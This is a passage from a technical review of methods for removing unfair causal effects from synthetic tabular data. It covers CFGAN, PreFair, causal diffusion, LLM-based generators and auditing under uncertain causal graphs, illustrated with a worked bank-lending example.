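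At the bank, the second generator would begin with approval rates of 0.70 under do(A = 1) and 0.30 under do(A = 0), and training would bring them closer together. To remove only the effect through postcode, the second generator feeds the changed A to the postcode network and keeps A = 0 everywhere else. The rates to equalise are then 0.42 and 0.30, and the difference of 0.12 is the effect through postcode. Each fairness notion requires its own version of the second generator and separate training, whereas DECAF can produce several tables from one trained model.

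CFGAN's penalty also doesn't determine how the effect disappears. Training could produce the approval chance 0.3 + 0.4R + 0.2B − 0.2A, where the three routes cancel each other out and a gap returns if a lender drops A.

On a simplified version of Adult with every column reduced to two values, CFGAN lowered the total effect of sex on income from 0.194 to 0.010. A separate version lowered the effect through marital status from 0.175 to 0.003. The accuracy of a standard classifier fell from 81.8% to 81.3% with the first version and 80.4% with the second. FairGAN also removed the total effect, but its table was almost three times as far from the real data as CFGAN's. These effects are differences within the generated tables, and Xu, Wu and colleagues did not report whether models trained on the tables treat real men and women alike, a test that many repaired tables fail.

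CFGAN's version of counterfactual fairness is also weaker than the original by Kusner and colleagues, which holds fixed everything recorded about a person. In the Adult experiment, CFGAN held only race and native country fixed, which gives four large groups. The average effect of sex in these groups was between 0.127 and 0.202 in the real data, and between −0.048 and 0.021 in the generated data. Because these are averages, large effects on individuals within a group could still cancel out.

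*Causal Fairness-Guided Dataset Reweighting using Neural Networks* (2023) confirms that CFGAN nearly eliminates the total effect on both Adult and COMPAS, but finds that reweighting real rows keeps the data closer to the original. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (2023) argues that CFGAN has no theoretical guarantee of the fairness it achieves, and that its two generators and two discriminators are hard to train together stably. Both papers propose rival methods, which could bias their assessments of CFGAN, but the difficulty of stable training is consistent with general experience with adversarial training.

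### PreFair and the choice of column pairs

Many private synthesizers contain no neural network at all. MST, one of the best known, builds a table from noisy counts:

1. It counts the values in each column and adds noise.
2. It chooses pairs of columns one at a time, favouring strongly associated pairs, until the pairs connect all the columns in a tree. The choice is partly random to protect privacy.
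3. It counts the combinations of values in each chosen pair, again with noise.
4. It generates each row one column at a time, using the counts for the pair that links the new column to one it has already generated.

This graph has no arrows and makes no claim about causes. A line between two columns means only that MST measured them together.

*PreFair* (Pujol, Gilad and Machanavajjhala, 2022) changed the second step. Before MST chooses any pairs, PreFair deletes every pair that joins an outcome column to anything other than an explanatory variable or another outcome. Every path from the protected attribute to an outcome must then pass through an explanatory variable, whatever order the columns are generated in. This gives justifiable fairness. The rule uses none of the privacy budget, because MST never measures the excluded pairs.

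With a single outcome, the result also holds for real people. The outcome's neighbours in the tree are all explanatory variables, so the best predictor uses only those variables and gives the same score to everyone who has the same values for them. The result is weaker with several outcomes, which Pujol, Gilad and Machanavajjhala allow because each separate release would further weaken the privacy guarantee. Suppose income and relationship status are both outcomes, and PreFair pairs them. A model that predicts income from relationship status would carry over whatever effect sex has on real people's relationships.

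PreFair's rule can exclude useful pairs unnecessarily, since a column that is neither protected nor explanatory may be harmless. Finding the strongest fair tree is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Pujol and colleagues also built a version that searches exhaustively. It finds the best tree when there is no privacy noise, but once noise is added it usually does worse than the simple rule. For a table of 15 columns, it measures all 105 pairs, while the simple rule makes only 14 choices, so each measurement gets a smaller share of the privacy budget and more noise.

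They compared the simple rule with ordinary MST at a privacy budget of 1. Census KDD is a larger income dataset, with 299,285 people. Each figure is a percentage of the result for ordinary MST:

| Dataset | Classifier accuracy | Parity gap | Gap among people with the same explanatory variables | Error in column pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 99.8% | 64% | 65% | 106% |
| COMPAS | 86% | 66% | 50% | 120% |
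| Census KDD | 99.6% | 63% | 23% | 101% |

Accuracy fell negligibly on the two income datasets, where the private data had little disparity to begin with, but substantially on COMPAS. The size of the benefit on COMPAS is less certain. In the table, the parity gap falls by a third, but the median gap over ten runs with the same type of classifier fell from 0.25 to 0.075. A few bad runs may have pulled up the average.

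### Cutting an undirected graph at the bank

PreFair covers one fairness notion and one synthesizer. Golob and colleagues (2026) extend it to DECAF's three main notions and to two more synthesizers that work from counts, PrivBayes and PrivSyn. For fairness through unawareness, they exclude only the pair that joins the protected attribute to the outcome. For demographic parity, they exclude any pair that would complete a path between the two, given the pairs already chosen.

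The bank's file shows how this differs from using surrogates. Suppose there is no privacy noise. Each column is 1 for half of all applicants, so the strength of a pair is just the difference that one column makes to the rate of the other:

- A and B: 0.60
- R and Y: 0.46
- A and Y: 0.40
- B and Y: 0.37
- A and R: 0.20
- R and B: 0.12

Ordinary MST takes the first three pairs, which connect all four columns. Under each notion it has to skip some of them. A model trained on each table would have these results on real applicants:

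| Notion | Pairs measured | Gap | AUC | Gap with surrogates | AUC with surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A–B, R–Y, A–Y | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Fairness through unawareness | A–B, R–Y, B–Y | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Conditional fairness | A–B, R–Y, A–R | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Demographic parity | A–B, R–Y | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.50 |

The gap is larger under unawareness than with a surrogate because the counts for postcode and approval come from the real file. Postcode therefore acts as a proxy for A, as it did when the bank deleted the A column.

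Enforcing demographic parity in MST's synthetic table does not carry over to real applicants here. MST selects the pair of qualification (R) and approval early, when it does not complete a path from A, and must then leave out the pair of A and qualification. The table satisfies demographic parity, but a model trained on it still uses qualification, so its gap on real applicants is the same as under conditional fairness.

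### Causal diffusion

Golob and colleagues also built a generator that combines DECAF's structure with diffusion. In training, a diffusion model adds random noise to real values and learns to predict the noise. To generate a new value, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. Most diffusion models for tables do this for the whole row at once. Causal diffusion instead uses a separate small model for each column, which takes that column's parents as input while removing the noise.

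The publisher removes an edge by substituting a surrogate value, as in DECAF. Training is easier than in DECAF because each model learns to predict the added noise, which is a fixed target, and does not have to be balanced against a discriminator.

### The experiment across nine generators

The nine generators belong to three families. MST, PrivBayes and PrivSyn work from counts. The causal adversarial family consists of DECAF and a variant based on the table generator CTGAN, plus a private version of each. The third family is causal diffusion, with and without privacy.

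Six of the nine generators offer differential privacy, and Golob and colleagues ran each of these at privacy budgets of 1, 10 and 1,000. Adding the other three generators gives 21 settings. The researchers ran each setting with four options (no cuts, or the cuts for one of the three fairness notions), two datasets, three choices of protected and explanatory columns, and five random seeds, for a total of 2,520 runs. They drew the causal graphs for the second and third families by hand.

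With no edges removed, the count-based generators matched the real data best. MST's average error over pairs of columns was 0.047 on Adult. But a model trained on MST's data had an AUC of 0.742, compared with 0.819 for causal diffusion and 0.839 for PrivBayes. MST uses a tree, which keeps few of the associations that help to predict income, even if it reproduces those few accurately.

For the main fairness results, Golob and colleagues trained a random forest on each table, tested it on real people's records, and reported the largest gap across the protected attributes. They left out settings where the table made without cutting edges gave an AUC of 0.6 or less, and used a privacy budget of 10 for the private generators.

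| Family | Cuts | Adult gap | Adult AUC | COMPAS gap | COMPAS AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based | None | 0.210 | 0.794 | 0.234 | 0.662 |
| | Unawareness | 0.192 | 0.795 | 0.192 | 0.666 |
| | Conditional fairness | 0.125 | 0.737 | 0.178 | 0.644 |
| | Demographic parity | 0.103 | 0.640 | 0.168 | 0.626 |
| Causal adversarial | None | 0.164 | 0.770 | 0.254 | 0.653 |
| | Unawareness | 0.144 | 0.762 | 0.216 | 0.649 |
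| | Conditional fairness | 0.036 | 0.612 | 0.219 | 0.620 |
| | Demographic parity | 0.018 | 0.535 | 0.160 | 0.554 |
| Causal diffusion | None | 0.159 | 0.805 | 0.218 | 0.647 |
| | Unawareness | 0.159 | 0.805 | 0.156 | 0.633 |
| | Conditional fairness | 0.039 | 0.622 | 0.159 | 0.601 |
| | Demographic parity | 0.025 | 0.493 | 0.137 | 0.515 |

The edge cuts for conditional fairness and demographic parity both reduced the gap in every generator family on both datasets. This supports Golob and colleagues' main conclusion that edge removal does not depend on DECAF's own networks.

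They also conclude that causal diffusion gives the fairest release. Averaged over the two datasets, its gap under conditional fairness is 0.099, compared with 0.128 for the causal adversarial family and 0.152 for the count-based family. Under demographic parity, the averages are 0.081, 0.089 and 0.136, respectively. But on Adult alone, the causal adversarial family has slightly smaller gaps than diffusion under both notions, so diffusion's lead comes entirely from COMPAS.

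The AUC is a more serious problem for the claim. Under demographic parity, causal diffusion scores 0.493 on Adult and 0.515 on COMPAS, which is no better than guessing. Filling in the outcome column at random could give a similar AUC and a gap of zero. The result for conditional fairness on Adult is more informative, because the AUC of 0.622 is still above chance. But the cuts that removed 76% of the gap also removed 60% of the model's advantage over guessing. The count-based generators lost about 19% of their advantage, though they removed 41% of the gap.

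Conditional fairness lowers AUC by about 0.07 on average, as Golob and colleagues report, but by 0.183 for diffusion on Adult. The choice of columns may explain part of that loss, since one of the three set-ups for Adult has only education and working hours as explanatory variables. In their own experiment on Adult, van Breugel and colleagues protected only sex and accepted more columns as explanatory. DECAF's cuts for conditional fairness left the same gap, 0.039, with an AUC of 0.769.

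### Why the unawareness cut did so little on Adult

The simplest cut, unawareness, removes the direct edge from sex to income. In the original DECAF paper, it lowered the gap on Adult, the most common dataset, from 0.198 to 0.054. It changed the gap much less in the other generators, by 0.001 for causal diffusion and by about 0.02 in the other two families.

This is partly because some graphs had no direct edge to remove. The hand-drawn Adult graph required an average of 0.75 cuts for unawareness, so some runs required none. The count-based generators sometimes had nothing to remove either. In 15 matched comparisons on Adult, none of the private graphs paired a protected attribute with income.

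The CFGAN experiment on the Adult dataset supports the same conclusion. Xu, Wu and colleagues left out direct discrimination because they found none in the original data at their threshold of 0.05. In their graph, paths through marital status accounted for 0.175 of a total effect of 0.194.

Another possible reason is that some columns in Adult nearly duplicate each other. Someone recorded as a husband is almost always male, so an income network that receives both sex and relationship can use either one to reproduce the same disparity and fit the data equally well. Cutting the direct edge from sex to income removes most of the gap if the trained network relies on sex, but does nothing if it relies on relationship. A publisher who wants only unawareness therefore can't count on a particular reduction in the gap, and would have to measure it for each trained generator.

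The cut was more useful on COMPAS. For causal diffusion, it lowered the gap from 0.218 to 0.156, about as much as the cuts for conditional fairness did, and kept a higher AUC.

### What each cut costs

Golob and colleagues divided the effect of conditional fairness by the number of edges removed. The reduction in the gap was about 0.03 per edge in both kinds of graph. The loss of AUC differed:

| Graph | AUC lost per edge, Adult | AUC lost per edge, COMPAS |
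|---|---|---|
| Causal graph with surrogates | 0.043 | 0.024 |
| Undirected graph with excluded pairs | 0.020 | 0.008 |

On average, cutting an edge in a causal graph reduced accuracy about 2.5 times as much as excluding a pair of columns from a count-based generator. The paper's explanation is that a surrogate makes a trained model extrapolate, while a count-based generator leaves out the pair before fitting anything. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate this effect. Excluding a pair can also preserve some accuracy by letting the remaining columns absorb part of the missing column's influence, as postcode did at the bank.

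They also report that cuts hardly affect how realistic the table is. The average error over pairs of columns changed by 0.001 under conditional fairness and 0.004 under demographic parity. But this average is not very sensitive to damage to the outcome, because in a table with 15 columns, like Adult, only 14 of the 105 pairs include the outcome. The fall in AUC is a better guide to what a user of the table would lose.

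### Privacy budgets and collapsed generators

Golob and colleagues found that a tight privacy budget barely interfered with the cuts, although the noise added by differential privacy can hide small groups. After the cuts for conditional fairness, the gap over the six private generators was between 0.09 and 0.13 at every budget from 1 to 1,000. After the cuts for demographic parity, it was between 0.08 and 0.12.

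Privacy still reduced the quality of the data. On Adult, the error of causal diffusion rose from 0.103 to 0.218 and its AUC fell from 0.819 to 0.791 at a privacy budget of 10.

The private version of DECAF failed much more severely. In 168 of its 360 runs (47%), every synthetic person had the same outcome. Those runs have no gap only because the outcome doesn't vary, which leaves a model nothing to learn. The private training method limits each person's influence on the discriminator and adds noise to every update. When Golob and colleagues used the same method with CTGAN's way of representing columns, only one of 360 runs collapsed like this, and with diffusion none did. The collapse therefore comes from combining private training with DECAF's type of discriminator, and either alternative is a better option for a publisher who needs both privacy and edge removal.

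### Language models as generators

A language model has no separate part for each column, so there is no parent value to replace. In *FairCauseSyn*, Nagesh, Wang and Rahmani (2025) instead put representative rows from the real data in a prompt that asks for new rows. A separate module checks each batch for realism and fairness. If a batch fails, they revise the prompt and try again.

Their data covered 299 heart-failure patients. Sex was the protected attribute and death the outcome. Clinical measurements such as blood pressure were mediators, and age was a possible source of spurious association. They trained a random forest and a causally fair predictor, FairAdapt, on both the real and the synthetic data:

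| Source of outcomes | Data | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded or generated | Real | −0.048 | −0.047 | 0.012 |
| | Synthetic | −0.043 | 0.000 | 0.006 |
| Random forest | Real | 0.006 | −0.016 | 0.009 |
| | Synthetic | −0.029 | −0.022 | 0.036 |
| FairAdapt | Real | −0.007 | −0.054 | 0.022 |
| | Synthetic | −0.002 | 0.008 | −0.010 |

Nagesh and colleagues report that the synthetic data differ from the real data by less than 10% on these measures. This must mean percentage points, because the indirect effect almost disappeared. The 70% reduction in bias they also report is the drop in the direct effect under FairAdapt from 0.007 to 0.002, which is half a percentage point in a dataset of 299 people.

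The random forest is the more important test for a publisher, who can't make users choose a fair predictor. The forest's direct effect was almost five times as large with synthetic data as with real data, so the experiment gives no reason to think an ordinary user of this table would get a fair model.

Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, come closer to edge removal. Their method, CFG, identifies the variables in a request, fits a model of them to population data, and obtains a causal diagram. The user then chooses which effects to remove. CFG changes the population model accordingly, draws the requested values from it instead of from the language model, and has the language model write them up as text.

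In their example, an analyst wants invented job applicants to test a public employment service. The analyst supplies sex and age, and asks for education, employment and salary. CFG can remove the direct effects of sex on employment and salary but keep those that run through education. Keeping the effects that run through a variable is safest if the analyst also accepts every earlier variable that sex affects and that influences it. Accepting education alone meets this condition, but accepting employment alone does not, because education affects employment.

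A request can also go against the causal direction, for example by giving an applicant's salary and asking for their sex. CFG then changes the population model before applying the known facts. In the bank example, a qualified applicant from the favoured postcode who got a loan has A = 1 with probability 0.89 in the original file. After the cuts for conditional fairness, the probability is 0.86, the same as it would be without knowing about the loan, so the approval no longer reveals anything about the applicant's group.

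Okanović and colleagues prove that their method works when the user removes all discriminatory effects, provided the causal assumptions hold. The guarantee applies to the changed population model, so it does not cover a model that someone later trains on the synthetic applicants and uses on real ones.

### Causal generators that aim only at realism

Some recent generators could remove causal edges as DECAF does with little change, although their designers had other aims. *TabSCM* (Jacob, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate model to each column, using diffusion for numerical columns and decision trees for categorical ones. Each model receives only the column's parents, so a publisher could remove an edge by replacing that parent with a surrogate when generating a row.

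TabSCM was tested on seven datasets for realism, usefulness and privacy, but not for equal treatment of protected groups. In the paper, "minority fairness" means a low rate of missed cases in the rarer outcome class. Training on Adult took 7 minutes for TabSCM and 394 minutes for TabDiff, a leading diffusion model that generates whole rows. TabSCM also produced fewer rows in which "husband" or "wife" contradicts the person's sex (0.11% compared with 1.60%). But models trained on TabSCM's Adult data had an AUC of 0.842, compared with 0.912 for those trained on TabDiff's. A publisher who chose TabSCM to cut causal edges would therefore start with less accurate data for Adult.

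A generator can be called causal without having causal edges to remove. *CausalDiffTab* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) learns a causal graph from the data but uses it only to penalise a diffusion model during training. One network generates all the columns together, so there is no separate parent input to replace. In the paper's tests, the method reproduced the Adult dataset slightly more accurately than TabDiff did.

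Tao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distributional Fidelity*, also penalise a single diffusion model, but their penalty keeps the effect of a treatment close to its value in the real data. They prove that realism alone does not ensure this. If 1% of people receive a treatment, a synthetic table can be within 0.01 of the real distribution and still give an average treatment effect that is wrong by any amount. Likewise, if a protected group makes up 1% of a bank's applicants, a very realistic table could greatly exaggerate or hide discrimination against them. In principle, a publisher could use such a penalty to push an effect towards zero instead. That would be closer to CFGAN than to DECAF, and each new fairness notion would require retraining the generator.

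## When the causal graph is wrong, incomplete or disputed

Every method for removing unfair causal routes starts from a causal graph. The graph in the lending example is correct because the example began with the bank's equations. A real publisher has to draw a graph or infer one from records, and either can be wrong. Experts also disagree about whether race or sex belongs in a causal graph.

### Where causal graphs come from

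People who know the subject draw most graphs in this field by hand, as Golob and colleagues did. They cannot consider every possible graph, since ten columns alone allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸, as Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*. Missing arrows need the most care. *Causal Fairness Analysis* explains that leaving out an arrow rules out an effect, while including one allows for an effect that may be zero.

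The same work offers a coarser graph, the standard fairness model, for people who can't specify every arrow. The analyst sorts the columns into the protected attribute, the outcome, the mediators, which the attribute may affect, and the confounders, which the attribute does not affect but may be associated with. The analyst doesn't need to know the arrows within a group.

Researchers can disagree even about whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator. *Causal Fairness Analysis* gives zip code as an example of a confounder, whereas van Breugel and colleagues treat postcode as an effect of race. If the bank classed postcode as a confounder, the direct effect would stay at 0.20 and the effect through qualification at 0.08. But the remaining 0.12 of the gap would count as a spurious effect instead of an indirect one, and a court that looked only for effects of A would miss the redlining.

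The alternative to drawing a graph is to use a causal discovery algorithm, which searches for graphs that fit the data. This works because different graphs can imply different independences. In the bank's file, qualification and postcode are independent among applicants with the same A, but dependent among those who also received the same decision. The decision must therefore be a collider between them, and with enough data an algorithm could infer that arrows run from both to the decision. It could also infer the arrow from A to the decision, because reversing that arrow would either create a cycle or make A a collider too.

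The directions of the other two arrows are harder to determine. A might affect both qualification and postcode, postcode might affect A, which affects qualification, or qualification might affect A, which affects postcode. All three graphs imply the same independences, so they belong to the same Markov equivalence class, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. Outside knowledge can help. If A is race, neither an applicant's qualification nor their current postcode caused it, so only the first graph remains.

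Discovery algorithms also rely on assumptions. Valério and colleagues use Best Order Score Search, which assumes faithfulness, no hidden common causes and no selection in who appears in the data. They acknowledge that real data often violate at least one of these.

### What survives a wrong arrow

DECAF can generate realistic data from any graph in the right equivalence class, although van Breugel and colleagues note that the true causal direction often gives simpler functions to learn. Whether it also makes the right cuts depends on the fairness notion. The three graphs that fit the bank's file give these results:

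| Graph | Cuts for demographic parity | Cuts for no indirect discrimination | Gap after the second set of cuts | Counterfactual score if A = R = B = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → R and A → B | All three | All three | 0 | 0.58 |
| B → A → R | All three | A → Y, R → Y | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| R → A → B | All three | A → Y, B → Y | 0.08 | 0.45 |

The cuts required for demographic parity, fairness through unawareness and conditional fairness do not change across the three graphs. The cuts for indirect discrimination do change, because they depend on directed paths. The counterfactual score also changes, because setting A to 1 cannot alter anything that causes A.

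A missing arrow can cause unfairness even under fairness notions that ignore the direction of arrows. Suppose the bank omits the arrow from A to postcode and aims for conditional fairness, with qualification as the explanatory variable. Postcode then looks harmless, so the bank cuts only A → Y, and a model trained on the table learns the score 0.2 + 0.4R + 0.2B. Among equally qualified real applicants, the two groups' average scores would differ by 0.12. A test on synthetic applicants would not reveal this difference, because the generator follows the same faulty graph and would make their postcodes independent of A.

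An extra arrow in the graph is safer than a missing one. It can add connections between columns but never remove them, so for these three notions it may cause unnecessary cuts but won't cause the publisher to miss a necessary one. A publisher who is unsure about an arrow should therefore usually include it and accept some loss of accuracy.

### DECAF's tests with faulty graphs

Van Breugel and colleagues tested DECAF with faulty graphs on the Credit Approval dataset. They added the same kind of bias against one ethnic group as in their main experiment, with a refusal probability of 0.8. They started from the 40-edge graph that their discovery algorithm had found and randomly removed, added or reversed edges. They ran each variation ten times.

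Removing edges lowered data quality and AUC, and removing more edges lowered them further. Adding or reversing edges did little harm to either. Van Breugel and colleagues report that DECAF still removed the bias consistently with every kind of error. They say this of the unawareness version and the version without cuts, but they presumably meant the demographic parity version instead of the latter, since a generator without cuts cannot remove bias.

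These results agree with the theory, but the test left out some of the most important errors. Van Breugel and colleagues did not let a new edge join ethnicity to any ancestor of approval, because this kept indirect bias constant. The experiment therefore can't show how much accuracy DECAF loses when a false edge creates an apparently unfair route. Reversed edges were also an easy test, since fairness through unawareness and demographic parity depend little on edge direction. The starting graph came from an algorithm run on only 379 applicants and may not have been the true one, so the test measured robustness to departures from a plausible graph.

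A second test created a hidden cause by deleting education level from both the data and the graph. The unawareness and demographic parity versions again removed about as much bias as FairGAN, with much better data quality and AUC. This is encouraging, but education was not a hidden cause of ethnicity, because the discovery algorithm was constrained so that nothing in the table could cause ethnicity. A hidden common cause of the protected attribute and the outcome would be a harder test.

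A hidden cause can bias the estimate of how much discrimination there was, as the bank example shows. Suppose, as in an earlier variation, that savings help people qualify and also raise the chance of approval by 0.2, but the file has no column for savings. At each level of qualification, applicants with A = 0 are about 8 percentage points more likely to have savings. If the officers favour the group A = 1 by 0.20, the file will show an advantage of only about 0.18 among applicants with the same qualification and postcode. If the officers ignore A, they will appear to favour the group A = 0 slightly. Even with a biased estimate, cutting A → Y still stops the best predictor from using A.

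### When data cannot determine an effect

An effect is identifiable if every model that fits both the graph and the data gives it the same value. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, set out the formulas for the standard fairness model. Without confounders, the direct effect is

direct effect = Σ [P(Y = 1 | A = 1, w) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0, w)] × P(w | A = 0)

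where the sum runs over every combination w of the mediators. Everything on the right is a frequency in the file. At the bank, the difference in brackets is 0.20 for all four combinations of qualification and postcode, so the direct effect is 0.20. One can calculate this without knowing anything about the noise in the equations.

Identification can fail when hidden causes affect both a mediator and the outcome, or when one variable lies on both fair and unfair paths, as income did in an earlier example. It also fails for most statements about individuals. *Causal Fairness Analysis* explains that observational data can never give the joint distribution of a person's outcomes under both values of the protected attribute, because nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person.

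Take the applicant with A = R = B = 0, whose score from the officers is 0.10. The earlier calculation assumed that the same random numbers determine qualification and postcode in the actual and counterfactual worlds, and gave an average score of 0.58 had A been 1. But suppose each applicant has separate, independent random numbers for the two worlds. Knowing that the applicant is unqualified with A = 0 then reveals nothing about whether they would be qualified with A = 1. They would have the group's usual chances of 0.6 for qualification and 0.8 for the favoured postcode:

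0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.70

Both models produce exactly the same file, so the bank can't find out from its records whether 0.58 or 0.70 is right.

If we allow any relationship between the two worlds that fits the file, the applicant's chance of being qualified with A = 1 lies between one third and 1, and their chance of having the favoured postcode lies between three quarters and 1. These ranges bound the counterfactual score between 0.58 and 0.90. Even the lower bound is far above 0.10, so the officers' score is unfair to this applicant in every model with this graph. The counterfactual score is exactly 0.58 if nobody would lose a qualification or a favoured postcode by having A = 1, which is plausible when A = 1 is the advantaged group.

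In other cases the bounds are too wide to show whether a score is fair. Under the score 0.3 + 0.4R, a qualified applicant with A = 0 gets 0.70. The score could have averaged anything from 0.30 to 0.70 had A been 1. With shared noise it would stay at 0.70, which makes the score fair to this applicant, but with independent noise it would average 0.54, which means the applicant benefits from having A = 0.

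All these bounds assume the graph is right. According to Valério and colleagues, Kilbertus and others published a method in 2019 that keeps the graph fixed but varies the strength of hidden common causes to see how much counterfactual unfairness they could produce.

Uncertainty about the graph can matter just as much. *CAFE* (Han, Lin et al., 2026) gives an example with a treatment, an outcome and one other variable, where every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Six linear models, one for each possible causal order, fit these data perfectly. Three of them predict that someone's outcome would have been the same if their treatment had been one unit higher, two predict that it would have been 1/2 higher, and one predicts that it would have been 1/3 higher.

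Han and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated problems to report the distribution of possible answers instead of choosing one graph. As they increased the data from 50 to 1,000 people, the error in its average prediction fell from 0.46 to 0.09, but the disagreement between the six models remained. Their method assumes that no variable is hidden and that noise is added to each equation. The bank's columns of zeros and ones do not fit the second assumption. The method gives the six graphs equal weight because of how its designers generated the simulated problems, not because of evidence in the data.

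### Fairness audits across many graphs

Valério and colleagues apply the same idea to counterfactual fairness. Their audit has four steps:

1. Resample the training data many times and run the discovery algorithm on each sample.
2. List every graph in each resulting equivalence class, excluding those that contradict what the analyst already knows.
3. Fit equations to each graph and use them to generate a counterfactual version of each person in the test set.
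4. Count how many of the classifier's predictions would switch, and report how much this share varies between graphs.

They first tried this on 1,000 simulated people with a protected attribute A and two other columns, X₁ and X₂. For a logistic regression that used only X₁ and X₂, they measured how many unfavourable predictions would become favourable if A changed from 0 to 1:

| Assumption about the graph | Average share that would switch | 95% interval |
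|---|---|---|
| None | 0.205 | 0 to 0.600 |
| A comes before X₁ and X₂ | 0.579 | 0.500 to 0.667 |
| No arrow from A to X₁ | 0.004 | 0 to 0.067 |
| No arrow from A to X₂ | 0.184 | 0 to 0.592 |

With no assumptions, the audit is inconclusive. An analyst who puts A first in the causal order would conclude that the classifier is very unfair, while one who rules out a single arrow would conclude, almost as confidently, that it is fair. A narrow interval is therefore no evidence that the analyst's assumptions are right.

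The COMPAS experiment used data on 6,150 defendants and three classifiers that did not use race. Assuming that race, age and sex come before the other columns and do not affect one another reduced the number of candidate graphs from 1,061 to 352. Depending on the classifier, between 27% and 42% of the White defendants predicted not to reoffend would have been predicted to reoffend had they been Black, and between 28% and 39% of the Black defendants predicted to reoffend would have been predicted not to reoffend had they been White.

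The intervals around these figures were very narrow, and for one classifier the interval had no width. But they account only for disagreement between the graphs. The test set of 1,230 people alone leaves a margin of error of a few percentage points. The audit also assumes no hidden causes and uses linear equations that give each person exactly one counterfactual. The audit is a useful check on the choice of graph, but its intervals are too narrow to express confidence in the overall conclusion.

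On Adult, the conclusion again depended on the assumptions. Without any, the audit found no clear discrimination, but the result was highly uncertain. Once Valério and colleagues assumed that age, native country, race and sex come first in the causal order, the audit found, with high confidence, unfairness against women. The assumption is reasonable for sex, since neither working hours nor occupation causes it. However, it made the estimate of the graph as a whole less certain, because it excluded unrealistic arrows that the algorithm had rated with high confidence.

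Berarducci and colleagues automate a simpler kind of analysis. In their tool, FairMind, the user names the outcome, the protected attribute, the mediators and the confounders. FairMind calculates the direct, indirect and spurious effects, and a language model turns the numbers into a written report. They show two analyses of the effect of sex on income in a revised version of Adult:

| | First analysis | Second analysis |
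|---|---|---|
| Confounders | Education | Relationship, native country |
| Mediators | Working hours | Working hours, occupation |
| Gap between men and women | About 0.19 | 0.174 |
| Direct effect | About 0.16 | −0.005 |
| Spurious effect | Small | 0.168 |

In the first analysis, most of the gap is a direct effect of sex. In the second, 97% of the gap is spurious, nearly all because of the relationship column. Berarducci and colleagues conclude from the second analysis that there is no substantial discrimination.

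The second conclusion is hard to defend. Sex partly determines the relationship column, which distinguishes husbands from wives, and the standard fairness model does not allow the protected attribute to affect a confounder. Reclassifying relationship as a mediator would probably turn most of the spurious effect into an indirect one. That would be consistent with the CFGAN experiment, in which most of the effect of sex on income passed through marital status. The first analysis has a similar problem because it assumes that sex does not affect education. FairMind's arithmetic can be correct in both cases, and a language model given only the results cannot detect that the user sorted the columns wrongly.

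### Whether race and sex are separable causes

Some critics think that even drawing the arrows with great care would not make a causal graph adequate. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to an assumption called modularity, which holds that one can change each causal mechanism in a graph without changing the others. In the Berkeley graph, for example, under this assumption one must be able to change how sex affects the choice of department while sex itself stays the same.

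They argue that this treats sex as an inherent trait, like shoe size, that causes separate social effects. In their view, many of these supposed effects are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a given society. This social meaning is also why sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong and not just irrational treatment based on a bodily feature. If women's position in education is part of what the category "woman" means, one can't remove the influence of sex on department and still be talking about the same category.

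Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose diagrams of what constitutes a social group instead of diagrams of what it causes. Such a diagram would help people ask how the meaning of the group would change if some of its features were different. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think a debate about fairness to a group has to begin with an account of what the group is.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion about race by elimination. If race does not exist, as racial sceptics hold, there is nothing to change in the counterfactual. If race is a social construction involving power and hierarchy, one arguably can't change it for one person without changing the rest of society. That leaves the view that race is a biological attribute, which they reject as scientifically outdated. They also ask which facts about a person should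 stay the same in the counterfactual, since this choice can determine whether a counterfactual statement is true.

According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, Judea Pearl and others hold that race can be a cause even if no one can manipulate it in practice. This answers the statisticians who accept only causes that an experimenter could manipulate, but it does not answer the claim that race and its supposed effects are not separate things.

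Kusner and colleagues reply more practically that researchers can experiment on aspects of race, such as how others perceive it. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this because there is no agreed perception of race. But an experiment does not need general agreement. If the bank's officers see one of two names on otherwise identical applications and approve those with one name more often, the name affected their decisions, whatever the correct theory of race is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would question the interpretation of even this experiment, because the officers respond to the name's social meaning. That seems right, but the name can still be a cause. A person can believe that race is socially constructed and also that being classified as a member of a race changes how officials treat people.

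The reply works best for the direct route. It is much weaker when the question is what an applicant's schooling, postcode and qualifications would have been if they had belonged to another race from birth. It is unclear what would count as the same person in that case, and no experiment on names could answer the question.

The objection is therefore a bigger problem for counterfactual fairness than for most of DECAF's cuts. When the bank cuts the arrow from A to approval, it replaces one input to the officers' decision rule and makes no claim about who the applicant would otherwise have been. Demographic parity and conditional fairness only compare real people in different groups. But the critics' broader point still applies to conditional fairness, because whether department or postcode is a legitimate explanation depends partly on what belonging to the group involves.

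### Holding the protected attribute fixed

In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) try to reason counterfactually without changing anyone's race or sex. They use backtracking counterfactuals, in which they suppose a different outcome, leave every equation in the causal model unchanged, and reason backwards to the circumstances that would explain that outcome.

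In their example, an employer makes an offer to anyone who belongs to the majority or has a qualification score above 0. Scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Minority applicants who receive an offer must therefore have scores above 0, with an average of about 0.8, while majority applicants who receive one can have any score, with an average of 0. The unfairness is that only minority applicants need a score above 0, and identifying it does not require hypothetically changing anyone's group.

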